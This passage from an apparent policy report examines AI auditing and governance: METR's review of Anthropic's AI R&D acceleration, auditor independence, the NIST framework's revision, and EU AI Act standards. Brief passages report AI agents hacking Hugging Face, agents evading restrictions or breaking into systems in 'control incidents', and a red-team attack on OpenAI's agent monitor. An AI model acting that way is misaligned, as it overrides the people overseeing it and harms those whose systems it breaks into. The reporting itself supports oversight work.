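METR's estimate of how much faster Anthropic is improving its models is very uncertain. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the benchmark scores implied a factor of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Staff in an informal poll said the best internal model made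 them about 12 times faster at their work. METR gave this little weight, because a researcher who sets up experiments faster still has to wait for a training run.

Readers can't check much of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to speed up their own AI R&D. That is a serious argument from a safety perspective too, though it also suits Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should subpoena the full report, which would let legislators see the evidence without giving it to competitors.

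Meanwhile, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions of the prospectus:

- **26 October:** Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- **2 November:** It added that this had already happened in the past, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.
- **10 November:** It said it had met the threshold, on the basis of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models.

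METR may have hastened the announcement, but the sequence of events would look much the same if METR had only measured what Anthropic was about to admit. METR's reports came out five days before the final version. METR had also been working at Anthropic since August, and Anthropic had reviewed its text for redactions, so the company presumably knew much of what was coming when it changed the prospectus on 2 November. But Anthropic also had its own data on newer models, and American securities law makes companies liable for misleading investors, which gives their lawyers a strong reason to disclose bad news. Anthropic also based its determination partly on forecasts, while METR's main estimate concerned progress that had already taken place.

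METR's effect on what the public knows is easier to establish. Without its review, outsiders would have seen only the August wording and would not have known that the private report was worded less confidently.

So far there is less to report about conduct. Anthropic says it is "evaluating the implications" of meeting the threshold. Its policy for that situation includes recording critical development work and using AI to watch for threats from human and AI insiders. These measures could be valuable, but the company had already planned them, and it hasn't said that it will train or release anything more slowly because of METR's findings.

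Accidents seem to have had a more direct effect. Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to improve safety after the year's misalignment incidents. The best example of an evaluation leading to a repair was narrower than the Anthropic study. METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found vulnerabilities. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected systems in use, though METR hasn't verified this. As with the face analysis software, the auditors found specific faults that engineers could fix without changing the company's plans.

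### Who pays and who can end the access

In New York, the employer chooses and pays the auditor. This arrangement, which is common in other industries, gives auditors a reason to go easy on their clients. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations in AI auditing, surveyed 152 participants and interviewed ten leaders of the field. They found that claims to have passed an audit were hard to verify because the profession lacked agreed standards. They recommended requiring independent audits against clear standards, publishing the key findings, and perhaps accrediting auditors.

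Some of the best evidence on how auditors are paid comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories hired their own pollution auditors. These auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that randomly assigned some factories to a different system. A central pool paid the auditors a fixed fee, the researchers assigned them to factories at random, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. Auditors in this system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories then polluted less. Because the experiment changed several things at once, these improvements can't be attributed to the central pool alone.

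In a similar system for AI, companies would pay into a fund, and a regulator or an audit board would choose the auditor. This would suit hiring software well, since many firms can calculate an impact ratio and a second firm can check the arithmetic. The fund could also keep separate budgets for discrimination and catastrophic risk.

Frontier models are a harder case. Few organisations have the skills to audit them, so a random draw would often pick the same ones. There is also no equivalent of a pollution reading to recheck. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving a personal view, argues that it is premature to talk of "auditing" the risk that an AI might try to escape human control, because there are no settled methods for measuring it.

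METR accepted no payment for its study at Anthropic, although it accepted free use of the company's models. It has also worked with OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, and acknowledges that they have provided access and free usage too. METR depends mainly on access, which a company can withdraw without giving a reason. Partway through the study, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR noted that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

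Gyges (2026) concludes in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. During the study, one member of METR's team received a job offer from Anthropic. The person declined it, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review their work.

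These conflicts are real, but METR has twice published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it simply does what the company wants. The objection about authority is stronger, because an evaluator's integrity won't restore its access after a company has withdrawn it.

The terms have improved. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), assessed another part of the August report for METR. Anthropic had the right to veto the whole review, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, by Boero (2026), reports that under an arrangement Anthropic announced in October, six METR employees work at the company with access similar to that of its own staff, and Anthropic can't veto what they publish. It can still require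 some redactions, but METR may disclose that they exist and whether they affected its conclusions.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also says that evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. Anthropic is in early talks with Hugging Face, which employs researchers such as Avijit Ghosh who work on ethical harms. An agreement could give people with that background a role alongside METR, whose main concern is catastrophic risk. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, stressed that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

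Evaluators also depend on employees' willingness to talk to them. On 1 October 2026, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said the researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026).

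*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) describes the account that the three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave in a letter and in online posts. Korbak reported being told that the reason was how Korbak had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the hack of Hugging Face, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes that OpenAI fired the three for putting safety ahead of its short-term interests. OpenAI replied that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but didn't say what information the researchers had mishandled.

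Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing what the researchers shared and what the rules allowed. Even if OpenAI's account is accurate, other employees now have a reason to say less to METR. The three researchers also fear that the company's statements about their dismissals have already discouraged open disagreement about safety.

Something similar happened in AI ethics when Timnit Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Gebru said she was fired, and Google said she resigned. A pooled fund wouldn't have protected any of these researchers. Reformers in both camps could instead ask for written rules about what employees may tell an auditor, and legal protection for employees who follow them.

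## The NIST AI Risk Management Framework and changes of government

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework is voluntary, so it doesn't need a regulator like New York's or access like METR's. But it belongs to a federal agency, and a new president can tell that agency to rewrite it. The Trump administration gave that instruction in July 2025. NIST was still working on the revision in late October 2026, so the 2023 text, which covers both safety and bias, remained current. The government bodies around the framework have changed much more, and work on fairness has lost more ground there than work on dangerous capabilities.

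### Seven characteristics and no ranking

Congress asked for the framework in a 2020 law. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) defines risk as a combination of how likely an event is and how much harm it would do. Risks can be "long- or short-term, high- or low-probability, systemic or localized", so neither ethics nor safety reformers have to argue that their concerns belong in the framework. NIST also lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI.

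| Characteristic | What it means |
|---|---|
| Valid and reliable | The system does what its intended use requires, and keeps doing it |
| Safe | Under defined conditions, it doesn't endanger life, health, property or the environment |
| Secure and resilient | It withstands attacks and unexpected events, or fails gracefully and recovers |
| Accountable and transparent | People can get information about the system and its outputs, which they often need to seek redress |
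| Explainable and interpretable | People can learn how it reached an output and what the output means |
| Privacy-enhanced | It protects people's anonymity, confidentiality and control over their information |
| Fair, with harmful bias managed | Its makers and users have dealt with harmful bias and discrimination |

NIST treats validity and reliability, the first of its seven characteristics of trustworthy AI, as a necessary condition for trust. It doesn't rank the other six, and it describes highly secure but unfair systems as undesirable. But it says that risks of serious injury or death call for the most urgent attention, which puts physical harm ahead of a lost job or a refused loan.

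NIST's definition of safety is narrower than many safety researchers would like, since they worry most about conditions that nobody thought to define. NIST partly covers those conditions under reliability, where it says a system should minimise harm even in a setting its designers didn't expect. Its account of fairness is much broader than the calculations in a hiring audit. It includes bias from society and human judgement as well as from data, and NIST points out that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to disabled people.

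### One system through the four functions

A company that makes DNA to order for laboratories might use an AI tool to block orders that could help someone build a dangerous virus. The tool may block honest researchers from some countries, and a malicious buyer may learn to disguise an order so that the tool lets it through.

Under "govern", the company makes an executive responsible for the tool, trains the staff who run it, and sets up a way for outsiders to report problems. It also plans how it would retire the tool safely.

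Under "map", the company writes down who orders DNA, which laws apply, and how much risk it will accept. It then estimates the likelihood and size of each harm, using past incidents and the views of people outside the team. For example, a wrongly blocked researcher might lose a month's work, and a dangerous order that the tool misses might contribute to an epidemic. At the end of this step, the company makes an initial decision about whether to use the tool.

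Under "measure", the company tests for both harms. It runs 500 legitimate past orders from Germany and 500 from Nigeria through the tool, which blocks 10 of the German orders and 60 of the Nigerian ones. The approval rates are 98% and 88%, giving an impact ratio of about 0.90 (0.88 ÷ 0.98). Biologists then submit 50 disguised dangerous orders, and four get through. On a stricter setting only one gets through, but the tool now blocks 20 German and 120 Nigerian orders. The approval rates fall to 96% and 76%, and the ratio to 0.79, just under the 0.8 threshold customary in hiring. Fifty attempts can't show how well the tool would stop a determined attacker, and NIST tells organisations to document the risks they can't measure.

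Under "manage", the company has to choose among the four kinds of response NIST lists, which are mitigating, transferring, avoiding or accepting a risk. The company could use the strict setting and pay biologists to review every blocked order within a day. It could keep the looser setting and accept more danger, or drop the tool and have people screen everything. Whatever it decides, it records the remaining risk and keeps a way to switch the tool off.

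Two companies could both follow the framework and make opposite choices. NIST says that measurement can reveal a trade-off but that resolving it depends on values. This is the kind of agreement Sunstein described, and it leaves the company selling the DNA to rank the harms.

NIST says in the framework that where "severe harms are actually occurring, or catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop until the organisation can manage the risk. This covers both the ethics camp's concern with current harms and the safety camp's concern with catastrophe. However, each organisation judges for itself whether its risks are that severe. NIST also concedes that using the framework won't by itself give an organisation the right incentives. It published the framework without evidence that using it made AI systems more trustworthy, and left that evaluation for later.

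### Who took part

According to NIST's online guide, *AI Risk Management Framework*, more than 240 organisations from industry, universities, civil society and government contributed to the framework over 18 months. They could answer a formal request for information, attend three workshops, and comment on a concept paper and two drafts. The Future of Life Institute, which later organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, sent comments. So did the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), which campaigns against surveillance and discriminatory algorithms.

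NIST brought the camps closer together in February 2024, when it launched a consortium of more than 200 organisations to support its new AI Safety Institute. The consortium's members included the safety groups METR, Apollo Research and the Center for AI Safety, as well as EPIC and the Center for Democracy & Technology, which are concerned with civil rights and present harms. Most of the leading AI developers also joined.

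Few other bodies have included so many groups from both camps. But members signed agreements with NIST, not with each other, so their membership shows only that they were willing to advise the same agency, not that they planned anything together. The government could therefore also change the terms for everyone at once.

### The generative AI profile

A profile adapts the framework to a particular technology or use. NIST's examples in 2023 were hiring and fair housing, both familiar subjects in AI ethics. In July 2024, NIST published a profile for generative AI, systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile names twelve risks and suggests more than 200 actions to address them.

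The first risk on the list is information or capabilities that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and harmful bias is sixth. The list is alphabetical, so the order does not reflect severity. It also includes environmental impacts and "information integrity", which covers misinformation.

The ethics camp got more of its agenda into the profile than the safety camp did. NIST listed only risks for which there was already evidence, leaving out speculative risks from more advanced systems. The list therefore included the misuse of AI to build weapons but not AI escaping human control. That limit was defensible in 2024, though it looks dated since OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face.

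### Two governments drop the word "safety"

On his first day back in office in January 2025, President Trump revoked his predecessor's main executive order on AI. NIST had written the generative AI profile in response to that order, but it kept the profile on its website.

In March 2025, *Wired* reported that NIST had sent the consortium's members a new agreement. The old one had asked for skills in "AI safety", "responsible AI" and "AI fairness", terms that spanned the safety and ethics camps. The new one reportedly dropped all three and asked members to prioritize reducing "ideological bias".

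Britain had already renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The institute had grown out of the taskforce that worried Lazar and Nelson. The government said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Britain had a Labour government by then, so Republicans were not the only ones moving away from work on bias.

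The American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after the president ordered federal departments to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". Giella (2026) notes in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some departments still use the old term.

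According to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. One director lasted only days in April 2026, and the next resigned after a few months. The centre has stopped publishing its research, including reports on how safely particular AI systems performed. Two former officials said the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices.

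Critics quoted by ABC News fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. Either way, outsiders in both the ethics and safety camps can no longer read its findings, so audit firms and campaign groups can't build on them.

### A revision with an odd target

The White House published its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. According to a notice on NIST's *Executive Summary*, a web version of the framework's opening pages, the White House told NIST in the plan to remove the framework's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change.

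These instructions fit the 2023 framework poorly, except on diversity. The framework doesn't use the words "misinformation" or "climate change", although it does recommend assessing the environmental impact of training models. The generative AI profile would be a better match for both topics. One part of the framework's "govern" function gives priority to diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility in the workforce that manages risk, and several other passages recommend diverse teams.

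A literal revision could therefore delete the passages on diversity but keep the instruction to test for bias and leave "fair, with harmful bias managed" in the list of characteristics. That would still be a loss, because a company has to think of a harm before it can measure it. In the DNA example, somebody had to suggest checking the Nigerian orders. NIST could also read its instructions broadly and cut the section on fairness, which discusses equity at some length.

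More than a year later, NIST had not replaced the framework. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that has advised state legislators on AI audits, wrote on 28 October 2026 that an update was still in progress. Its article, *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits of frontier AI*, calls the 2023 version the only generally recognised framework of its kind. The framework also kept its name despite the change of vocabulary. NIST's main page on AI, *Super intelligence* (2017), has a new title but still lists the "AI Risk Management Framework".

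NIST promised in 2023 to update the framework through an open process and to hold a formal review, with outside input, by 2028. If it keeps that promise, the revision will give groups from both camps a reason to work together again. But the White House chose what to remove before any review, so commenters will be arguing about a decision already made.

### What each camp kept

Both camps' content survives in the framework, at least for now. NIST's newer work leans towards security and loss of control:

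- **April 2026:** NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page announced plans for a profile on critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.
- **October:** CAISSI joined the NSA, the US signals intelligence agency, in publishing ten practices for "control incidents", in which AI agents take significant actions that their users didn't intend. The examples include agents that get around restrictions, move sensitive data, or break into other systems.
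- **November:** NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on incidents, including cyberattacks on AI systems and harm from misuse, malfunction or unintended actions.
- **November:** NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) invited comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability that people gain from using AI. Safety researchers often use the term for the help a model gives to someone making a weapon.

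NIST left loss of control out of the 2024 profile as too speculative, but it is now the subject of official guidance. A biased decision could perhaps count as a malfunction, but none of these four projects is mainly about discrimination. The four are only a selection, though, and they don't show what the revised framework will contain. CAISI worked on two of them, but a different part of NIST, the Information Technology Laboratory, runs the framework.

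This record partly confirms the safety camp's fear that rules about discrimination could lead a new government to scrap a joint standard. The White House did target the ethics camp's content, but it asked for cuts to the framework rather than its abolition, and the safety content has not been harmed by sharing a document with fairness. Ethics campaigners could find the record less encouraging, since the arrangement hasn't protected the fairness content from the cuts.

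The safety camp's position isn't secure either. In autumn 2026 the White House set up a Super Intelligence Force to carry out an accord with six frontier developers. Daws (2026) reports in *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* that the plan would let the Director of National Intelligence permit industry leaders to create their own organisation for safety and security standards. If that organisation took over the standards for frontier models, developers would write their own rules, and neither camp would have the right to comment that it had at NIST.

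### Whether state laws preserve the 2023 text

State legislators have used the framework as a baseline for their own laws, including some on audits. How each law refers to the framework determines whether the 2023 text still applies in that state after a federal revision. Colorado's AI Act, as passed in 2024, gave companies some legal protection if they followed the "latest version" of the framework. A Texas law of 2025 does something similar for the "most recent version" of the generative AI profile. Under such wording, a revision by NIST changes what the state recognises without a vote by its legislators, so the cuts would apply under state law too.

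A state could avoid this by naming the 2023 edition, version 1.0, in its law. But the law would rely on a document that predates AI agents, and the state would have to amend it to benefit from any improvements in later editions.

The Colorado and Texas laws also accept other recognised frameworks, so a company could instead follow an international standard that still covers fairness. It might also keep using the 2023 edition after NIST replaces it, but it would then have to persuade a court or the state's attorney general that the replaced edition still counted as recognised.

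## The EU AI Act: who writes and checks the standards

The EU AI Act is binding law, unlike the NIST framework, which companies can ignore. But the Act leaves much of the technical detail to others. A private committee is writing the standards for high-risk products, where discrimination is a leading concern. A separate code of practice covers the most capable models, where catastrophic risk gets most of the attention. Ethics and safety groups both wanted the law to cover general-purpose models, but the split between the standards and the code has since given them little reason to work together.

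### From the law to the CE mark

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. Employment is one of eight areas in which the Act treats certain uses of AI as high-risk. The others are biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, essential services such as credit and benefits, law enforcement, migration, and courts and elections. Once the rules apply, the company will have to go through these steps:

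1. It builds the software to meet the Act's requirements on risk management, data, record-keeping, instructions for employers, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
2. It sets up a quality management system, a set of written procedures that make particular people responsible for designing, testing, approving and correcting the product.
3. It compiles a technical file on how the software works, what data it learned from, how it performed in tests, and which standards the company followed.
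4. It carries out the conformity assessment or, for some systems, goes to a notified body.
5. It signs a declaration that the software complies, adds the CE marking that products need for sale in the EU, and enters the software in an EU database.
6. It monitors the software in use and reports serious incidents to national authorities. If it changes the product substantially, it needs a new assessment.

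A hiring-software company does the fourth step itself, through a procedure called internal control. Its staff check that the quality system and the technical file meet the Act's requirements, and that they built the product the way the file describes. Nobody outside the company has to read the file before the software goes on sale, although a national authority can demand it later.

A notified body would do much more. It reviews the quality system and the file, and can run its own tests and examine the training data. If that isn't enough, it can ask for access to the model's parameters, which is close to the white-box access Casper and colleagues want for auditors.

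Few AI systems will need an outside check. Of the eight high-risk areas, only biometrics can require a notified body. For products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, the body that checks the product also checks its AI. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by the lobbying watchdog Corporate Europe Observatory, cites an estimate that 10 to 15 per cent of AI systems are high-risk. The group considers self-assessment for most of these systems an important win for industry.

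Even a biometrics company can assess itself if it has followed harmonised standards that cover all the requirements. If those standards don't exist yet, or the company has followed only some of them, it must go to a notified body. A complete set of standards will therefore probably reduce outside checks on face recognition. This puts ethics reformers in an awkward position, because improving the standards also helps companies avoid an independent examination sooner.

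### Making "appropriate" checkable

Under the Act, the risk that remains after a company has taken precautions must be "acceptable", and the company must take "appropriate" measures against bias. Two conscientious engineers could apply those words to the same hiring software and reach opposite conclusions, so a harmonised standard is supposed to give them the same test.

In a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the European Commission described how it will judge the standards. A standard must be clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. Its tests must be reproducible, so that others can verify a company's demonstration of compliance. Its requirements should concern the product, not the competence or resources of its maker. The Commission cites a standard in the Official Journal only after this review.

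A standard on bias could require the hiring company to test its software on at least 500 people from each of several groups, calculate the impact ratios, and fix the software if any ratio is below 0.8. Two testers with the same software and data would then reach the same verdict. But the committee could instead require companies to choose a suitable threshold and write down their reasons. One company might choose 0.9 and another 0.6. Software with a ratio of 0.7 would fail at the first company and pass at the second, and both could show that they had followed the standard.

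Standards writers tend to prefer rules about process to rules about outcomes. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee, told Corporate Europe Observatory that standards often concentrate on process, which makes it harder to enforce an outcome. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who spent years in standard-setting, warned that a company can tick every box "and then the harm may still be there".

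The drafts cover more than a hiring audit in New York does. The *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026) from the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) describes a draft on bias that covers both datasets and design choices, but only bias that the provider or user didn't intend. The draft on risk management covers health, safety and fundamental rights, with explicit attention to vulnerable people. It also includes methods for deciding whether a company's precautions have reduced the risk to an acceptable level. These methods will matter more than the list of harms, because a company can list discrimination as a risk and still conclude that its product has an acceptable amount of it.

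### Who sits in JTC 21

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC to write the standards. These are private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, such as AFNOR in France. They do the work through a joint committee on AI called JTC 21.

Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public sources and found 143 people who appeared to take part. Of these, 54 worked for companies and 24 for consultancies (together 55 per cent). Another 23 came from universities and think tanks (16 per cent), and 13 from civil society (9 per cent). Microsoft and IBM had four current employees each. The count relies on what people posted online, so it may miss some kinds of participant more than others.

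In written answers to the group in January 2025, the European Commission (2025) accepted that industry was still the majority. A year later it told the Ombudsman that, in a survey by the committee's inclusiveness group, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. But ETUC reports that only 146 of 195 eligible people answered the survey, so "more than half" could be as few as 74 people. If everyone who didn't answer worked in industry, those 74 would be 38 per cent of the committee. People may also have been classified differently in the two counts, since a consultant paid by a technology company might tick "independent".

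Votes matter more than head counts, and the national bodies hold the votes. Corporate Europe Observatory found that companies supplied more than half of the members of AFNOR's AI committee, while civil society supplied 4 per cent. On the British equivalent, two of 89 members came from civil society. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations. They had to present positions agreed by their national committees, but a large company can join several of these committees and influence those positions too. One expert described learning that people from seven countries who had made much the same point all had the same line manager.

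EU law gives four organisations funding and a right to take part, but no vote. They are ANEC (representing consumers), ETUC (workers), ECOS (the environment) and Small Business Standards (small companies). They have some influence over the drafting. Small Business Standards leads the working group responsible for risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But ETUC gets about €366,000 a year from the EU for all its work on standards, in every industry, which would be a negligible expense for Microsoft.

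The Commission names three other active civil-society groups: 5Rights, which campaigns for children's rights online; Equinet, a network of public equality bodies; and Algorithm Audit, a Dutch group. All three are closer to AI ethics than to AI safety, and none works mainly on catastrophic risk. SaferAI, a French safety group, has also worked on the standards. Safety groups have less reason to attend than ethics groups because the committee's current task concerns products such as hiring software, not frontier models.

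Outsiders can't tell whether the two camps support each other inside the committee. Participants agree not to reveal who said what, and even Commission officials can see only which national body appointed an expert, not who employs that person. The best-documented joint effort is the inclusiveness group, which ETUC and Small Business Standards proposed in 2023. That alliance is between workers and small companies, who both struggle to match the resources of large companies, rather than between AI ethics and AI safety reformers.

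### How the first standard got through

The quality management standard is a good test of whether industry controls the committee, because large technology companies wanted a different one. An expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that the companies pushed for ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard that a Microsoft employee had edited.

The main problem was that standard's definition of "risk", which covers risks to the organisation, while the AI Act concerns risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the international definition could weigh harm to job applicants against its own opportunities and profit. The argument delayed work on quality management by more than a year. The Commission decided that the international standard was unsuitable, and the committee wrote a new one.

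ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reports that the working group agreed on its text unanimously in October 2025. That month, the board that oversees CEN and CENELEC tried to speed up the work by letting the committee publish a standard without a final vote if the public enquiry went well, and by asking small groups of experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts. Some experts objected, and the committee's chair drew up a plan to address their concerns.

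In January 2026, national bodies rejected the draft quality standard at public enquiry, and the committee received 1,288 comments. The committee revised the text, and on 19 October 2026 the Commission announced that it had cited the revised standard, EN 18286:2026, in the Official Journal, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*.

So the companies that wanted the international standard didn't get it. But this outcome depended on the Commission, which knew what the law required and could refuse to cite anything weaker. It will be harder for the Commission to do the same when the argument is about how much bias is acceptable, since the Act doesn't define that.

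### Should engineers settle questions about rights?

Earlier harmonised standards dealt with matters such as how easily a toy catches fire. Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell, researchers at the Institut Polytechnique de Paris, point out that the AI Act is the first law to use them to show compliance with fundamental rights. Natalia Giorgi of ETUC accepts that standards are useful for technical details, but thinks legislators shouldn't leave decisions about rights to private organisations.

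The European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into this complaint in September 2025 and acknowledged that the committee would have to make "broader discretionary choices" as well as technical ones. Those choices include how much protection people should have. An engineer can measure an impact ratio of 0.7 but has no special authority to decide whether rejected applicants should have to accept it.

The Commission argues in its defence that it has the final say. Its staff review the standards, and Parliament and national governments can object to one even after publication. In *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), a decision of 25 November, the European Ombudsman found no maladministration and accepted that this review is meaningful, but still encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies to be more open.

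The Commission also says it can't interfere with technical content if the standard was developed properly and matches the law. That limit weakens its defence, because a threshold for bias can look like technical content and still determine who gets a job interview.

Karen Yeung and her co-author Shaw propose instead that the Commission take charge of politically contested rules itself, through "common specifications", according to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*. The Act already allows this. The Commission isn't planning to do it, but says it will reconsider if the finished standards are inadequate. Companies would still lobby the Commission, as they did over the Act, but voters and journalists could see who was responsible for the decision.

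Parliament can't write a test for each product, so sending every question back to the legislature isn't realistic. If nobody writes the tests, companies will decide for themselves what "appropriate" means. Discrimination law still applies when there is a standard, so a rejected applicant can sue an employer that used compliant software. It would be reasonable for engineers to handle measurement and for public officials to set the thresholds and explain them. The ethics groups' objection to the present arrangement is strong, but it doesn't require giving up on standards.

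### The campaigns to cover general-purpose models

The Commission's 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by their intended use. This scheme suited general-purpose models poorly because the same model can write a poem, screen a job application or help with a cyberattack. A developer could argue that its model had no high-risk purpose and leave the legal duties to whoever built a product on it.

In April 2023, the AI Now Institute published a brief against this exemption, written with researchers from the Distributed AI Research Institute, the Mozilla Foundation and elsewhere. More than 50 experts and organisations signed it. They argued that the models carry risks however customers use them, because developers choose the training data and the design. A small company that adds a language model to its hiring software can't inspect that data or retrain the model if it is biased. The signatories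 therefore wanted rules that covered the whole life of a model and prevented developers from escaping responsibility with a legal disclaimer. They also warned against narrow evaluations that would become a box-ticking exercise.

The Future of Life Institute, from the safety camp, had been making a similar argument in Brussels since 2021. It said that rules for particular uses would miss systems without a particular use, and that exempting them would shift the burden from a few large developers to many smaller European companies. The institute worried more about what more capable models might do in future, while AI Now stressed harm that was already happening.

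Both campaigns faced strong opposition. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) found that 66 per cent of the meetings on AI held by members of the European Parliament that year were with corporate interests, up from 56 per cent in 2019–22. After Parliament made clear that it wanted to regulate foundation models, the companies turned to the Commission and national governments. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers instead of binding rules.

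The negotiators reached a compromise in December 2023. All developers of general-purpose models must document them, publish a summary of the training data and have a copyright policy. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the models, protect them from theft, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

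Each camp got something it had asked for. The two main campaigns signed some joint open letters but mostly worked separately. Separate campaigns were enough to win a vote because legislators only had to decide whether the law should cover the models, not which harms the developers should examine first.

The definition of systemic risk postponed that choice. It covers serious effects on public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, but only where the risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities. An introductory passage in the Act mentions both biological weapons and harmful discrimination. The drafters of the code of practice soon had to apply this definition, and so faced the difficulty Sunstein saw in agreements on general principles.

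### How discrimination left the code's mandatory list

The code gives developers a practical way to comply with the rules on general-purpose models. The Commission appointed independent experts to chair the drafting, including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist known for warning about catastrophic risk; Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament; and Nuria Oliver, another computer scientist. Rishi Bommasani, who had worked on the safe-harbour proposal for researchers, helped lead the group on transparency.

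Almost 1,000 organisations and individuals expressed interest in taking part, but model developers had workshops with the chairs that other groups didn't attend. In a later report, Corporate Europe Observatory and the German organisation LobbyControl said that large companies had "structural advantages from early on", as quoted in Agence Europe's *Two NGOs denounce intensive lobbying by digital giants*.

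The drafts show what happened to discrimination.

| Version | Risks that every developer of a systemic-risk model had to assess | Where discrimination stood |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; manipulation; large-scale discrimination | On the mandatory list |
| Third draft, March 2025 | Cyberattacks; the same weapons; loss of control; harmful manipulation | On a second list, which developers could consider |
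| Final code, July 2025 | The same four as in the third draft | Part of a required search for other risks, including risks to fundamental rights |

There were reasonable arguments for the change. The Act limits systemic risk to dangers specific to the most advanced capabilities, and a small, cheap model can discriminate as badly as a frontier one. The rules for high-risk systems also address discrimination where it does the most damage, when an employer or a bank uses the software. A shorter list would let evaluators do each test more thoroughly.

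The European office of the Center for Democracy & Technology objected that the third draft made the protection of fundamental rights optional. Several members of Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested that the drafters were narrowing a law that Parliament and national governments had already agreed on. The text of the Act supports these objections well, since both the definition of systemic risk and the introductory passage cover harm to fundamental rights. A biased model can also affect thousands of products at once, which is hard to catch with rules that apply to a single product.

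The final code partly reversed that change. A developer must now look for systemic risks to fundamental rights, as well as to health, safety, security and society, and must assess and manage any it finds like the other systemic risks. But the developer decides whether large-scale discrimination by its model meets the definition of a systemic risk, while every signatory has to assess the risk from biological weapons.

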